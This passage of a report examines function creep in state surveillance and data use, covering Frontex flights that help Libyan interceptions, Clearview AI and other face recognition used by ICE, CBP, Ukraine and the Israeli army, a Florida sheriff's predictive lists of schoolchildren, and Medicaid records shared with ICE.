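Frontex's main defence is that maritime law obliges it to alert the responsible rescue centre when it finds a boat in distress, and in much of this area that centre is Libya's. Human Rights Watch replies that Frontex must also respect the ban on returning people to torture or persecution. Alerting the Libyan centre doesn't prevent Frontex from also alerting every ship nearby, however lawyers reconcile the two duties.

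Human Rights Watch wants Frontex to issue a mayday call whenever it finds an overcrowded, unseaworthy boat in open water, but Frontex reserves these calls for an "emergency, where lives are at stake". It issued 21 in the central Mediterranean between January 2020 and April 2022. Even if it had issued all 21 in 2021, they would have covered fewer than 5% of that year's detections.

Rescue ships were sometimes available. Sea-Watch describes a case from 22 January 2021 in which a Frontex plane circled above 81 people for more than 40 minutes. The charity ship Ocean Viking was operating in the area, but Frontex did not contact it, and a Libyan patrol boat took the people back. Sea-Watch infers from the flight track that the plane guided the Libyans. It does not say how far away Ocean Viking was, so the ship might not have arrived first. Three weeks later another charity ship, Open Arms, rescued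 40 people in Malta's zone and took them to Sicily, after a Libyan crew had tried to block the ship's dinghy.

Calling a mayday for every boat would make cargo ships divert more often, might lead captains to take the calls less seriously, and might set a Libyan crew and a charity racing to the same boat. These are reasonable grounds for using judgement about when to broadcast, but they don't explain why Frontex withholds details when it does broadcast. Monroy reports that several of its calls on channel 16 omitted the boat's course and speed, and that Frontex did not supply them when Sea-Watch aircraft asked. Libyan forces reached those boats first.

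A Libyan interception may still save people from drowning, and a fair assessment of the flights must count that. But maritime law requires rescuers to take people to a place of safety, and the European Commission acknowledges that Libya cannot guarantee migrants' safety, according to the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, 2026). In October 2026 the EU nevertheless signed a further €25 million in funding for work in eastern Libya, including border management and search and rescue.

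In 2026, Frontex tested whether drones and a ship could work as one system. Two drones flew from an Italian Coast Guard patrol ship in the central Mediterranean and completed 150 flight hours over 19 days, Unmanned Airspace reports. This arrangement comes close to what Human Rights Watch has recommended, because a crew that finds a boat in distress can go to it, though its orders would still determine whether it took the people to Europe.

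### Internal oversight and the European Parliament

Frontex has a fundamental rights officer, who monitors its work and advises its executive director. Article 46(4) of the Frontex regulation requires the director to suspend or end an activity if there are serious or persistent violations of rights. The director, not the officer, decides whether to apply this rule, which makes it a weaker safeguard.

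The officer has been willing to give unwelcome advice. In 2023, hundreds of people drowned off Greece when an overcrowded boat sank hours after Frontex had spotted it. According to Eurac Research, the officer recommended that Frontex withdraw from Greece, and the European Ombudsman opened an investigation. Frontex did not withdraw from the country.

During an interception on 19 June 2026, Frontex gave Libyan forces the position of a boat with children on board and then watched them run it over, according to EUobserver, which drew on an internal fundamental-rights report. Refugees in Libya, a campaign group, summarises the reporting in *FM v Frontex*, its record of its court case against the agency. Internal monitoring recorded the incident, but only after Frontex had shared the boat's position.

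The European Parliament has more power over Frontex, including its budget and the law that governs it. In 2022 it refused to sign off the agency's accounts for 2020, which embarrassed Frontex but did not ground any aircraft. Demirel's questions have been more useful to outsiders because they produced the annual figures for alerts and interceptions. But Parliament learns about the alerts long after Frontex has sent them.

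### The courts

Sea-Watch sued Frontex in the EU's General Court for its documents about the interception of 30 July 2021. In April 2024 the court largely sided with the agency. Human Rights Watch reported that the court let Frontex withhold documents on public security grounds without explaining its refusals in detail. The court did find that Frontex had wrongly concealed the existence of more than 100 photographs.

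The EU's highest court has since made such secrecy riskier. On 18 December 2025 it revived two claims for damages by Syrians whom Greece had moved to Turkey. In one, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Joint return operations* (2025), Greece and Frontex transferred a family a few days after they had arrived and said they wanted asylum. In the other, a man named Hamoudi says Frontex was complicit when Greece forced him back to sea in 2020.

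Verfassungsblog's *Frontex Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains that people who sue Frontex rarely have access to its flight logs or video, but if they can produce serious indications of its involvement, such as footage and witness statements, the agency must now answer with its own records. Its silence can count against it. Frontex must also check for itself whether an operation is lawful and cannot simply rely on a member state's approval. The court did not find Frontex liable but sent both cases back to the General Court. Völkerrechtsblog's *Restoring the Equality of Arms in Pushback Litigation* (2026) noted in March that no court had yet held the agency liable for pushbacks.

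A Sudanese asylum seeker living in hiding in Libya filed FM v Frontex, the case that bears directly on surveillance, in October 2024. He wants the General Court to declare that Frontex broke the law by failing to suspend or end the activities that give Libya the positions of boats. His supporters say that Frontex sent Libyan authorities 2,200 emails with boat positions between 2021 and 2023. Frontex argued that the case was inadmissible, but in April 2025 the court postponed its ruling on that question and ordered the agency to submit a defence. The case was still pending in October 2026.

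Verfassungsblog expects the December rulings to help FM, but his case differs from Hamoudi's. Hamoudi wants compensation for something he says happened to him, while FM fears what will happen if he tries to cross. Even if the court accepts that Frontex shares boats' positions, it could decide that Libya is responsible for what its forces do, or that FM's own link to the harm is too weak.

In S.S. and Others v Italy, the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg ruled a complaint about a Libyan interception inadmissible. EU Law Analysis (2026) contrasts the Strasbourg court's approach to events outside a state's territory with the EU court's stricter line on Frontex. A government can therefore reduce its legal exposure by leaving interceptions to another state's ships.

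### The 2026 proposal

EU leaders are considering a larger Frontex before the courts have ruled on what it already does. *EU officials meet to strengthen border agency as activists sue* (Mcneil, 2026) reports that on 1 October 2026, while ministers discussed stronger border controls in Luxembourg, campaigners presented what they called new evidence of data-sharing with Libya. On 27 October the Commission proposed creating a force that could deploy within 24 hours and giving Frontex a central role in deportations (The Brussels Times, *EU border control*, 2026). Amnesty International USA objects in *EU* (2026) that the plan would extend the agency's powers beyond the EU without extending its human rights obligations.

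Parliament and national governments still have to negotiate the new law. They could use it to require Frontex to alert every ship near a boat in distress and to publish what happened to the people on board.

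## Face recognition for abused children, the war dead and hostages

Investigators urgently need to identify or find children in abuse videos, dead foreign soldiers and hostages, but police files are little help because most of these people have never been arrested. Face recognition software for this work needs a much wider set of faces to search, and an agency that has it can identify almost anyone. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the Ukrainian government and the Israeli army all adopted face recognition at least partly for such searches, and all later used it for other purposes.

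### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company founded in 2017, copies photographs from social media and other public web pages and makes a template of every face. When a customer uploads a picture, the software compares the face with every template and returns links to the pages where similar faces appeared, which often give a name. By late 2023 the database held 40 billion images, about five for every person on Earth, as Bergengruen reported in *Ukraine’s ‘Secret Weapon’ Against Russia Is a Controversial U.S. Tech Company*.

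Police used Clearview from the start, so it was not a humanitarian tool that police adopted later. The company was quietly selling access to law enforcement by 2018, and more than 600 agencies eventually signed up. Any function creep is in the reasons each agency gave for having the tool.

A gallery this large makes lookalikes a serious problem. The National Physical Laboratory's tests of a different product implied about one false match per hundred million comparisons. At that rate, one search of 40 billion images would produce about 400 false matches. Software can hide most of them by showing only the highest-scoring matches, and if the right person is in the gallery, their photographs will probably come first. If they aren't, the first result will be a photograph of a stranger who looks like them. Somebody therefore has to check each result against other evidence, and how carefully they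 do so depends on the agency's rules and how rushed it is.

### From abused children to a broad range of investigations

The Child Exploitation Investigations Unit of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) bought the agency's first Clearview accounts in June 2019. The unit belongs to Homeland Security Investigations, the branch of ICE that investigates crime. Another branch carries out deportations. Internal emails that ICE (2022) released include Clearview's proposal for three one-year accounts with unlimited searches.

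The emails also show why the unit wanted them. In February 2020 a detective in Düsseldorf asked Clearview for access in an urgent case of child sexual abuse. Clearview did not operate in Germany, so it forwarded the request to ICE. The unit replied the same day that it should be able to help, and asked for screenshots of the victim with the abuse removed.

In 2023 investigators spent three weeks running Clearview and other software on years-old abuse images, and insiders said this led to hundreds of identifications of children and abusers, according to Biometric Update's *US Homeland Security is using Clearview AI to crack pedophile cold cases*. Clearview said that investigators cropped the images they uploaded to show only faces. An abused child is unlikely to be in any police gallery, but may well be in a relative's holiday photographs. Clearview is useful here because it holds a huge stock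 of pictures of people who aren't suspected of anything, which is also the feature that most alarms its critics.

ICE probably planned to use Clearview AI for more than child abuse cases even when it first bought the tool. ACLU of Northern California's *Records Provide More Insight into ICE Use of Clearview AI* quotes an email thread of 20 June 2019, before ICE paid, about extending the tool to "any other criminal or person-of-interest categories [they] wish[ed] to pursue". The ACLU, a civil liberties group that sued for the documents, attributes the plan to ICE. But its square brackets show that it changed the pronoun, and if the original read "you wish", the words may have been Clearview's sales pitch.

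Actual use soon spread too. An ICE centre that investigates immigration benefit fraud searched Clearview, and an ICE presentation linked the software to arrests for identity theft in June 2020. The ACLU asks whether ICE was checking applicants for immigration benefits, but the answer isn't in the records it obtained.

ICE's privacy safeguards lagged behind its purchases. On 27 June 2019, six days after the first payment, an internal review concluded that Clearview needed an impact assessment. On 4 September a privacy official emailed the unit, saying that the service touched on "a lot of hot button issues" and asking how it worked. The unit bought three more accounts the next day. In February 2020 one of its section chiefs discovered that field agents were using Clearview too, and the unit had to ask around to find out who had licences or free trials.

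The assessment appeared in May 2020, nearly eleven months after the first purchase. EPIC (2020), a US privacy group, quotes the assessment's central promise that a match would never be "the sole basis" for establishing probable cause, determining wrongdoing or denying a benefit. The rule is sensible, but an investigator looking for an abused child has no benefit to deny, so the mention of benefits suggests that ICE already expected to use face recognition in immigration cases.

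In a briefing document, ICE (2024) defended its use of commercial face recognition by saying that the software had helped to identify several people who had exploited children, and that all the images were public and open to its staff anyway. The second argument is weak, because an agent can look at any public photograph but can't compare a stranger's face with 40 billion of them without the software. The document also required staff to make reasonable efforts to identify someone by other means first.

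The detailed rules in a memo from ICE (2021) also required training. They allowed agents to collect photographs of possible suspects or victims of "a crime or administrative violation". Overstaying a visa is an administrative violation, so the phrase seems to cover people who have committed no crime. Another memo that March described the permitted uses more narrowly, as certain types of criminal investigation within "specific, defined parameters". Neither memo limited the software to child abuse cases.

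Contract records show how the purchases grew. The figures for 2021 and 2024 come from HigherGov, a site that tracks government contracts. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI wins biometrics contract with U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement* reports the $224,000 order. *List of contracts matching your search criteria* (2026), from the government's own database, FPDS, lists the 2025 purchases by US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency that polices the border.

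| Date | Buyer | Price | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | ICE | Redacted | Child exploitation unit |
| August 2020 | ICE | $224,000 | Child exploitation "and ongoing criminal investigations", according to Clearview's chief executive |
| September 2021 | ICE | Up to $2,287,500 over three years | None beyond "enterprise licenses" |
| September 2024 | ICE | $1,102,500 for one year | "Forensic software"; the tender's label names the child exploitation unit |
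| June 2025 | CBP | $45,000 in two orders | None |
| September 2025 | ICE | $3,750,000 for one year, up to $9,225,000 over two | Child sexual exploitation and assaults on officers |
| February 2026 | CBP | $225,000 | Intelligence work on passengers and other threats |

The stated purpose widened unevenly. HigherGov lists the 2024 order under a tender named after the child exploitation unit, four years after the identity theft arrests that ICE connected to the software. By 2025, the price had more than tripled, and ICE had added assaults on law enforcement officers to the stated purpose, which are unrelated to missing or abused children.

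ICE's documents for the 2025 purchase also differ on its scope. The contract's short public description mentions only child exploitation and assaults. But the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported*, an entry in a log of US immigration policy, quotes a document in which ICE wrote, before the award, that the software would support "a broad range of investigations including identifying, locating, and apprehending suspects".

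Assaults on officers are serious crimes, and searching for an attacker's face in a video is ordinary detective work. The problem is that many such videos would show protests against immigration raids. The same log cites a January 2026 Washington Post report that immigration officers were using face recognition and other tools to monitor anti-ICE protest networks, including US citizens. The log's summary does not name the face recognition software, so it is not evidence that officers used Clearview in this way.

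CBP, the US border agency, never claimed to be buying Clearview for abused children. Its contract of February 2026 gives the software to its intelligence division, which runs the National Targeting Center, to help find passengers who threaten national security, public safety or "lawful trade and travel". According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, analysts would use it in their daily work and not only in investigations. Strictly speaking, CBP is therefore a new customer and not an example of function creep. ICE is the better example, because it kept the original reason on its contracts while it used the software for more.

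### Mobile Fortify

ICE officers also use a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to identify people they stop in the street. Unlike Clearview, which searches photographs from the web, Mobile Fortify searches government records. According to DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*, ICE began using it on 20 May 2025. An officer points a phone at someone's face or fingers, the app sends the images to CBP, and CBP's software, from the Japanese company NEC, returns possible matches with biographical details.

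The app draws on more than 200 million images across federal databases, according to Biometric Update's *Trump administration expands facial recognition while erasing oversight policy*. CBP had mainly used such technology at airports and other ports of entry, to check that travellers match their documents. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* quotes a leaked email telling deportation officers to use the app on "people whose identity ICE officers do not know". Identifying a stranger on the pavement is a very different function from confirming a traveller's identity, though both can use the same photographs.

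The system behind Mobile Fortify was originally used for border control, so the app is a case of function creep, but not from a humanitarian purpose. DHS nevertheless lists "victim protection" among the app's benefits. The app may sometimes protect victims, for instance if an officer meets a trafficked woman without papers, but the email gave deportation staff a much broader instruction.

In its 2025 inventory, DHS classified the app as high-impact and already deployed, but listed pre-deployment testing, the impact assessment, operator training and an appeals process as still in progress. EPIC (2025) found that officials had acknowledged that a privacy assessment was needed, then decided that existing documents were sufficient. EPIC (2025) called for ICE to stop using the app, noting that nobody can opt out of a scan and that the government keeps the data for 15 years, even for US citizens.

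Cox (2025) revealed the app in *ICE Is Using a New Facial Recognition App to Identify People*. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union told him that Congress had never authorised DHS to use face recognition in this way. The department had removed its 2023 directive on face recognition from its website in February 2025, three months before ICE began using the app.

### Ukraine

Clearview offered Ukraine free use of its software within days of the Russian invasion in February 2022. Its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, wrote to officials that the software could help "to prevent harm, save innocent people and protect lives". The defence ministry began using it on 12 March.

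The first well-known use was to identify dead Russian soldiers. Clearview had copied more than two billion images from Russian social networks, so a photograph of a body could lead to the soldier's profile and then to relatives. Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister for digital transformation, said Ukraine messaged the families so that they could retrieve the bodies, and that many had, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI facial recognition being used to deliver news*. The interior ministry also put the names in an online database, which listed more than 71,000 Russians by November 2023.

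This was both humanitarian work and propaganda. Russia was playing down its losses, and the ministry set up the database to contradict it. A message telling a mother that her son is dead may be a kindness or an attack on Russian morale, depending on who sends it and what else it says. In an interview reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a journalist asked Ton-That whether the IT Army, pro-Ukrainian volunteer hackers, was using Clearview to contact families. He said this did not match anything the company knew, though someone might have shared a screenshot, and that the policy was to tell families humanely.

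By April 2022, Ukrainian officials had made more than 8,600 searches on dead or captured Russians, FindBiometrics reported. About 20 months into the war, according to Bergengruen, more than 1,500 officials in 18 agencies were using Clearview's software, and the company counted at least 350,000 searches. Officials credited it with helping to identify more than 230,000 Russian soldiers and officials. If each identification took one search, about two thirds of all searches succeeded, a high rate for a collection that included grainy pictures and burned faces. The figures come from Clearview and a satisfied customer, the Ukrainian government, and they don't include a count of mistakes.

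The new uses were increasingly remote from the battlefield. Border guards and police used Clearview to look for infiltrators at checkpoints and to identify citizens who had lost their papers. Prosecutors for Crimea used it to name more than 70 members of a pro-Russian militia, whom the authorities could then arrest if they entered Ukrainian-held territory. The State Bureau of Investigation used it to find business owners who had kept working with Russian companies, and also used it on drug dealers unconnected to the war. The bureau's head of IT called the tool "an integral part of our work".

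However, checkpoint use was suggested from the start. *Ukraine begins using Clearview AI’s facial recognition technology against Russia* (Fabiani, 2022) quotes a Clearview adviser who told Reuters in the first days that the authorities could vet people at checkpoints. The spread to ordinary crime is a clearer case of function creep, as would be the spread to customs and banking if Fedorov's plans go ahead.

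Clearview's spread to new uses also produced its most humanitarian result. The Crimean prosecutors used it to search for children whom Russia had taken from Ukrainian orphanages and shelters, and found 198 of them in family photographs on Russian social media. They could confirm that the children were in Russia or occupied territory and identify who had adopted them. If Ukraine had restricted Clearview to identifying the dead, nobody would have made those searches. A rule against function creep needs a way to approve uses like this one, which probably few people outside Russia would oppose.

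A wrong match matters more when the person in the picture is alive. If the software misidentifies a body, the wrong family hears that their son has died, which they can disprove by phoning him if he is alive and reachable. At a checkpoint, soldiers may have a minute to decide whether a driver is an infiltrator. Albert Fox Cahn, a privacy campaigner, warned in a Reuters report carried by NDTV that a mismatch could get civilians killed. Ton-That replied that nobody should rely on Clearview alone, and that users had to take training and enter a case number and a reason before each search. An auditor could use those entries to work out what each agency was searching for, but Ukrainian officials have been reluctant to tell campaigners how they use the tool or how long they keep the data.

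### Gaza: the search for hostages

Israel first used face recognition in Gaza to look for the people Hamas had taken hostage on 7 October 2023, according to Frenkel's *Israel Deploys Expansive Facial Recognition Program in Gaza* (The New York Times, March 2024). Her account relies largely on Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously, and the army declined to discuss its capabilities. Three of her sources said they were speaking out because they thought the programme wasted time and resources, a grievance that gave them no obvious reason to exaggerate its reach.

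The officers said that after the ground invasion, the army increasingly looked for anyone with ties to Hamas or other armed groups. Soldiers carried cameras into Gaza and set up more at checkpoints on the roads people were using to flee the fighting. The programme collected the faces of Palestinians without their knowledge, and had picked out hundreds of people by the time Frenkel wrote. Some independent evidence supports this. The Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US military academy, cites a November 2023 report by the UN's humanitarian office that displaced people had to show their identity cards and undergo "what appears to be a facial recognition scan".

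It is less certain that the search for hostages came before the wider search. Frenkel also reports that, after the attack, commanders told an intelligence unit to draw up a "hit list" of the Hamas members who had taken part, and that the army then brought in Corsight, an Israeli face recognition company. Finding the attackers may have been an aim from the beginning, and Israel was already scanning Palestinians' faces in the West Bank. But the move from searching for named attackers to searching everyone who walks down a road was a large one, and it appears to have come with the invasion.

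Corsight also makes Apollo 4, which the National Physical Laboratory evaluated in 2026. One officer said the company's software struggled in Gaza with grainy footage and hidden faces, and sometimes wrongly flagged civilians as Hamas militants. Officers supplemented it with Google Photos, the free service people use to sort family pictures. They uploaded pictures of known people and used the photo search to find those faces in other images. Google said the product "does not provide identities for unknown people", which is true, but the army supplied the identities itself.

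Frenkel names one person who was wrongfully detained, the poet Mosab Abu Toha, and his case did not involve a false match. On 19 November 2023 he was walking through a checkpoint with his family when soldiers told him to put down his three-year-old son and step out of the crowd. He had shown no identification, but within half an hour they called him by his full name. He says they then held him for two days and beat him, and that soldiers later told him it had been a "mistake".

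The officers told Frenkel that the software had recognised Abu Toha correctly and found him on a list of wanted people. He was on the list because somebody in his home town had named him as a Hamas operative, though no specific intelligence supported the claim. The army said at the time that it had intelligence about contacts between several civilians and terror organisations. Abu Toha denies any connection with Hamas. The error was in the list, so better software would not have helped him and would only have found more of the people whom prisoners and neighbours had named.

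The number of other people the army wrongly detained is unknown. One anonymous officer said that false matches occurred but gave no number, and people misidentified this way may never have learned why soldiers picked them out. Journalists at The New Yorker campaigned for Abu Toha's release, but most detainees have no such support.

### Food distribution in 2025

In May 2025 Israel backed a new system for feeding Gaza, run by the American Gaza Humanitarian Foundation. Aid groups briefed on it expected that people would have to submit to face recognition to get food. Israeli officials said one advantage was the chance to screen out anyone connected with Hamas, according to Dawn's *Palestinians storm aid centres despite concerns over checks*. Biometric Update's *Israel seeks funding for plan to require facial recognition* reports that a spokesman for UNICEF, the UN children's agency, said the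 plan went against basic humanitarian principles.

Whether anyone scanned faces at the sites is disputed. *U.S. contractors say their colleagues are firing live ammo* (2025), an Associated Press report in the Philadelphia Inquirer, relies on one anonymous security contractor for the claim that someone did. He said some cameras had face recognition, and that a known person's name and age appeared on a screen that American analysts and Israeli soldiers watched. He also said staff had orders to photograph anyone who looked "out of place" and that the pictures went into the database.

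The agency could not verify his account of the software. It saw live video labelled "analytics", which he said meant the camera had face recognition, and an internal report about a card of photographs of "persons of interest". Neither shows that face recognition was used, because the label could mean many things and guards can pass round photographs without any software.

Safe Reach Solutions, the company that ran the sites, said it had never used biometrics and that accusations of intelligence-gathering were false. The foundation dismissed the main source as a "disgruntled former contractor" whom his employer had fired for misconduct, according to The Republic's *Organization denies AP report*. An unnamed Israeli security official said the army had neither developed nor operated any screening system inside the sites, which doesn't rule out a system run by a contractor.

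The denial about intelligence work is harder to accept than the one about biometrics. For *US security firm overseeing Gaza aid also conducting intelligence operations*, Blau and Czerny obtained internal messages suggesting that the company used images from cameras, drones and satellites to identify Hamas operatives. That is evidence of intelligence work but not of biometrics, since an analyst could identify people in the images by eye. Even if the contractor was right, this would not be function creep, because officials had promoted screening as a benefit of the system from the start. The objection would instead be that hungry people had to accept surveillance to get food.

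### Fines, a settlement and agency rules

European regulators have been the strictest with Clearview. Authorities in Austria, France, Greece, Italy and the UK have found its practices illegal, and several countries have imposed large fines. The company kept collecting images anyway, and according to Ton-That its gallery grew by 400% between the start of the war in Ukraine and late 2023. European regulators have little power over an American company whose main customers are American police, and the German detective's email shows that a foreign force could get a search done without being a customer.

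The main legal limit in the United States came from Illinois's strict law on biometric data. In 2022 Clearview settled a lawsuit that the American Civil Liberties Union had brought under that law. The settlement largely stopped Clearview from selling access to private companies nationwide and barred sales to Illinois police for five years. It did not stop government agencies that already had the software from using it for other purposes, and ICE's largest contract came three years later.

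ICE therefore depended on its own rules, which deal mostly with how agents search. Agents should take the training, try other methods first and treat a match as a lead. An agent could follow all of these rules while looking for someone who had overstayed a visa. The first contract limited use more tightly in one respect, because it provided only three accounts in a single unit, but free trials let field agents get around that limit and the enterprise licences of 2021 removed it.

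Free access also weakened control in Ukraine and Gaza. Clearview gave Ukraine its software, and Google Photos is free. Buying a tool normally requires one person to write down what it is for and another to approve it. This is a modest safeguard, as ICE's contracts show, but an agency that accepts a free tool in an emergency may not have even that.

In Ukraine, Clearview's case numbers provided some control over searches. No comparable control is publicly known for Gaza, and one officer told Frenkel that the guidelines on whom to stop were intentionally broad. The rules of war that the Lieber Institute discusses, such as distinguishing civilians from fighters, apply mainly to attacks and offer much less protection to people whom soldiers only scan and detain.

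An emergency is a good reason to adopt a tool quickly, but it gives little indication of when to stop using it. Juan Espíndola, a researcher at the National Autonomous University of Mexico, told Bergengruen that even if the invasion of Ukraine ends, "there will always be the threat". Child abuse has no end date either. The strongest outside pressure on Ukraine to stop using Clearview may come from its application to join the European Union, where several governments consider Clearview illegal. Ukrainian civil society groups have warned that keeping the software could damage the bid.

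## US school and health records used to predict crime and find immigrants

Schools and health services keep detailed records on people to help them. In Pasco County, Florida, the sheriff's office used such records to list children it thought likely to become criminals. In 2025 the US government began giving immigration authorities enrolment data from Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, so that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) could use the home addresses to find immigrants.

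### The list of schoolchildren

Pasco's school district runs an Early Warning System that tracks every pupil's grades, attendance and behaviour so staff can help those at risk of failing. When the district considers a child academically at risk, it tells the parents. The district also paid the sheriff $2.3 million a year to station 32 deputies in its middle and high schools, and gave the sheriff's office access to the system.

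*Pasco's sheriff uses grades and abuse histories to label schoolchildren potential criminals*, a Tampa Bay Times investigation (Bedi and McGrory, 2020), revealed that the sheriff's office was using its access to these records to look for future offenders. In its 82-page intelligence manual, the office wrote that most police forces can't find out which children have "low intelligence" or come from "broken homes", but that it could. Lieberman (2020) quotes its stated aim of identifying young people "who are destined to a life of crime".

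The office combined the school data with the state's child welfare database, which Florida police may search to investigate abuse and find missing children, and with its own files on matters such as custody disputes, runaways and curfew violations. Its system rated each child in 16 categories as on track, at risk, off track or critical. The office said 420 children were on the list, about 1.4% of the more than 30,000 pupils in the schools it covered. Far more than 420 pupils must have had a poor grade at some point, so the office must have narrowed the list further, perhaps by requiring bad ratings in several categories.

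The office did not tell the children or their parents. Kurt Browning, the schools superintendent, said he hadn't known that the office was using school data this way, and neither had two principals.

The sheriff's office said the list only helped deputies offer "mentorship" and "resources", such as fishing trips and free clothes. In the Washington Examiner's *Florida sheriff keeps 'secret list' of potentially criminal students*, a spokesperson said the list covered children at risk of truancy, self-harm, substance abuse, becoming victims or committing crimes. But the manual mentions none of these risks except crime, and it encouraged deputies to use their relationships with pupils to find "the seeds of criminal activity". One school deputy's performance review praised him for filing nearly two dozen intelligence reports on at-risk children.

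Some deputies probably helped. In the summer of 2011 they made hundreds of home visits to at-risk children and offered support, but on the same visits they asked about local crimes and arrested children who had broken probation or curfew.

### Abuse as a reason to help and a reason to suspect

The published criteria show how the office turned signs that a child needed help into signs that the child might be dangerous.

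| Record | Why an agency kept it | What made a child "at risk" of crime |
|---|---|---|
| Grades | The school district wanted to help pupils who were falling behind | One D |
| Attendance | As above | Three or more absences in a quarter |
| Abuse or neglect | The child welfare department protects children from it | Having suffered it |
| Violence at home | As above | Having witnessed it |

Social workers use abuse records to identify children who have been harmed and need help, whether or not the abuse predicts anything. The sheriff's office used the same records to predict whether those children would harm others, a use that depends entirely on how well abuse predicts crime.

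The office cited a 2015 study that found people with several childhood traumas were more likely to become serious, violent offenders. David Kennedy, a criminologist whose research the manual cites, called the link "extremely weak". He told Bedi and McGrory that the method would probably pick out a large group of children, most of whom would never get into serious trouble.

The study and Kennedy could both be right, because a higher risk can still be a low one. Suppose that one child in 100 becomes a serious offender and that abuse triples the risk. Then 97 of every 100 abused children would not become serious offenders, and a list that included every abused child would be wrong about those 97.

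A school could accept that error rate when offering extra tutoring, since a child who didn't need it would lose little by getting it. Suspicion does more harm, because deputies who are watching a child are more likely to notice and report minor offences, and the reports then seem to justify the watching. In Pasco, Black pupils and pupils with disabilities were already twice as likely as others to face suspension or referral to police. Children also can't undo having been abused, or challenge a list they haven't been told about. Under these criteria, a girl who told a teacher that her father hit her could have made herself more likely to be listed.

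Browning defended the arrangement by saying the district's agreement required the sheriff to use the data "for official law enforcement purposes". That was the sheriff's purpose rather than the school's, so using the data to look for future criminals arguably complied with the agreement. The sheriff's office said the data sharing went back 20 years, which helps explain why nobody at the district asked what had changed. This is close to Koops's definition of function creep, because the sheriff's office put the data to a different kind of use under the access it already had.

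### Home visits and the 2024 settlement

The office ran a separate programme for people it called "prolific offenders", which the Tampa Bay Times' *Targeted* had exposed two months earlier. A computer gave people points for each arrest, even if prosecutors later dropped the charges, and for merely being a suspect. It raised the score of anyone who appeared in five or more police reports, even as a witness or victim. Every three months it produced a list of names, from which analysts chose 100.

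Deputies then went to these people's homes repeatedly. The newspaper counted more than 12,500 checks from September 2015 onward and almost 1,000 targets, an average of about a dozen visits each. At least one in ten targets was under 18. Deputies went at least 21 times in about five months to the home of Rio Wojtecki, a 15-year-old whose only charges came from stealing motorised bicycles with a friend. They also fined families for overgrown grass and missing house numbers. One former deputy said deputies were told to make targets' lives miserable "until they move or sue".

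Three parents told the newspaper that they didn't mind the visits, and two of them were glad of help with their teenagers. The other families called the visits unhelpful or unbearable. The sheriff's office credited the programme with a fall in property crime, but property crime fell about as much in the seven largest police jurisdictions nearby. Violent crime rose only in Pasco. This comparison can't isolate the programme's effect, but it gives the sheriff's claim little support.

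Four residents sued in 2021. The office told the court in 2023 that it was phasing out the prolific offender list, according to Reason (2024), and the two sides settled in December 2024, just before trial. The *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) contains these main terms:

- A Florida sheriffs' insurance fund pays the four plaintiffs $105,000 in total, out of which they cover their own legal fees.
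- The sheriff confirms that he has stopped labelling people prolific offenders under the office's 2018 manual and making repeated visits without suspicion.
- He promises not to return to a substantially similar programme.
- The court keeps the power to enforce the agreement.

The two sides disagree about what the sheriff conceded. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024), written for the Institute for Justice, which represented the plaintiffs, says the sheriff admitted repeated constitutional violations. In a statement carried by the Florida Phoenix (2024), he called the settlement "strictly a financial decision". The settlement states that the visits went beyond anyone's right to knock on a door and interfered with family life and liberty. But it also records that the sheriff denies liability and that the court had not found his written policies unconstitutional in themselves.

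The settlement does not mention the school list of 420 children. After the newspaper began asking questions, the office started drafting a policy for school deputies that emphasised support more. The US Department of Education opened an investigation in April 2021, according to The Oracle's *Pasco County schools must protect minors from profiling and privacy violations*, an opinion piece in a student newspaper. The Justice Department later reached a separate settlement with the school district over discrimination against pupils with disabilities, including referrals to police. That settlement did not directly address the sheriff's programme, according to SPLC's *P.A.S.C.O. Coalition Responds to Settlement Agreement*, a statement from local campaigners.

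### Medicaid data for ICE

For years, officials told Medicaid enrollees that nobody would use their information for immigration enforcement, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *HHS shares personal information on Medicaid recipients with immigration enforcement agency*. Most enrollees are citizens, but the records also cover immigrants, including some without legal status, because Medicaid pays for emergency treatment of people who don't otherwise qualify.

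In June 2025 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the part of the US health department that oversees Medicaid, gave enrollees' data to DHS. The Associated Press revealed the transfer, and a group of states sued on 1 July, with others joining later to bring the total to 22. On 9 July the health department and ICE signed an agreement giving ICE direct access to a database with records on more than 78 million people, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*.

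Judge Vince Chhabria suspended both the sharing and ICE's use of the states' data on 12 August. He objected that the departments had dropped a longstanding policy, on which states, clinics and patients relied, without showing that they had thought the change through. He saw nothing inherently unlawful in DHS getting data from a health agency. After the departments published their reasons, he let part of the sharing go ahead on 29 December.

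The government relies mainly on an immigration statute under which any federal agency's information on the identity and location of foreigners in the country "shall be made available" to DHS on request. The states replied that DHS's right to request data does not authorize CMS to hand it over, and that privacy and benefits laws restrict disclosure.

Judge Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sided with the government on this point in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025). He reasoned that DHS's entitlement would be meaningless if other agencies could refuse. The rules under HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, and the Privacy Act both allow disclosure for law enforcement, and the Privacy Act protects only citizens and permanent residents.

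The states also argued that patients had relied on the old assurances. ICE had decided to give "little to no weight" to reliance by people in the country unlawfully. Chhabria called the departments' documents "hardly masterpieces" but found them sufficient under a test that gives agencies a lot of leeway.

If he is right about the statute, DHS was always legally entitled to these addresses, and only agency policy had kept them from ICE. That weakens the claim that the government broke the law, but it makes the promise to patients look worse, because the agencies that made it could withdraw it at any time and did so after people had handed over their details.

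The December order allowed CMS to share six items: citizenship, immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number. It covered only people "not lawfully residing in the United States". CMS could share nothing if it could not separate their details from those of citizens or legal immigrants, or from medical records. These limits protect only data from the 22 states that sued.

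### The injunction in 2026

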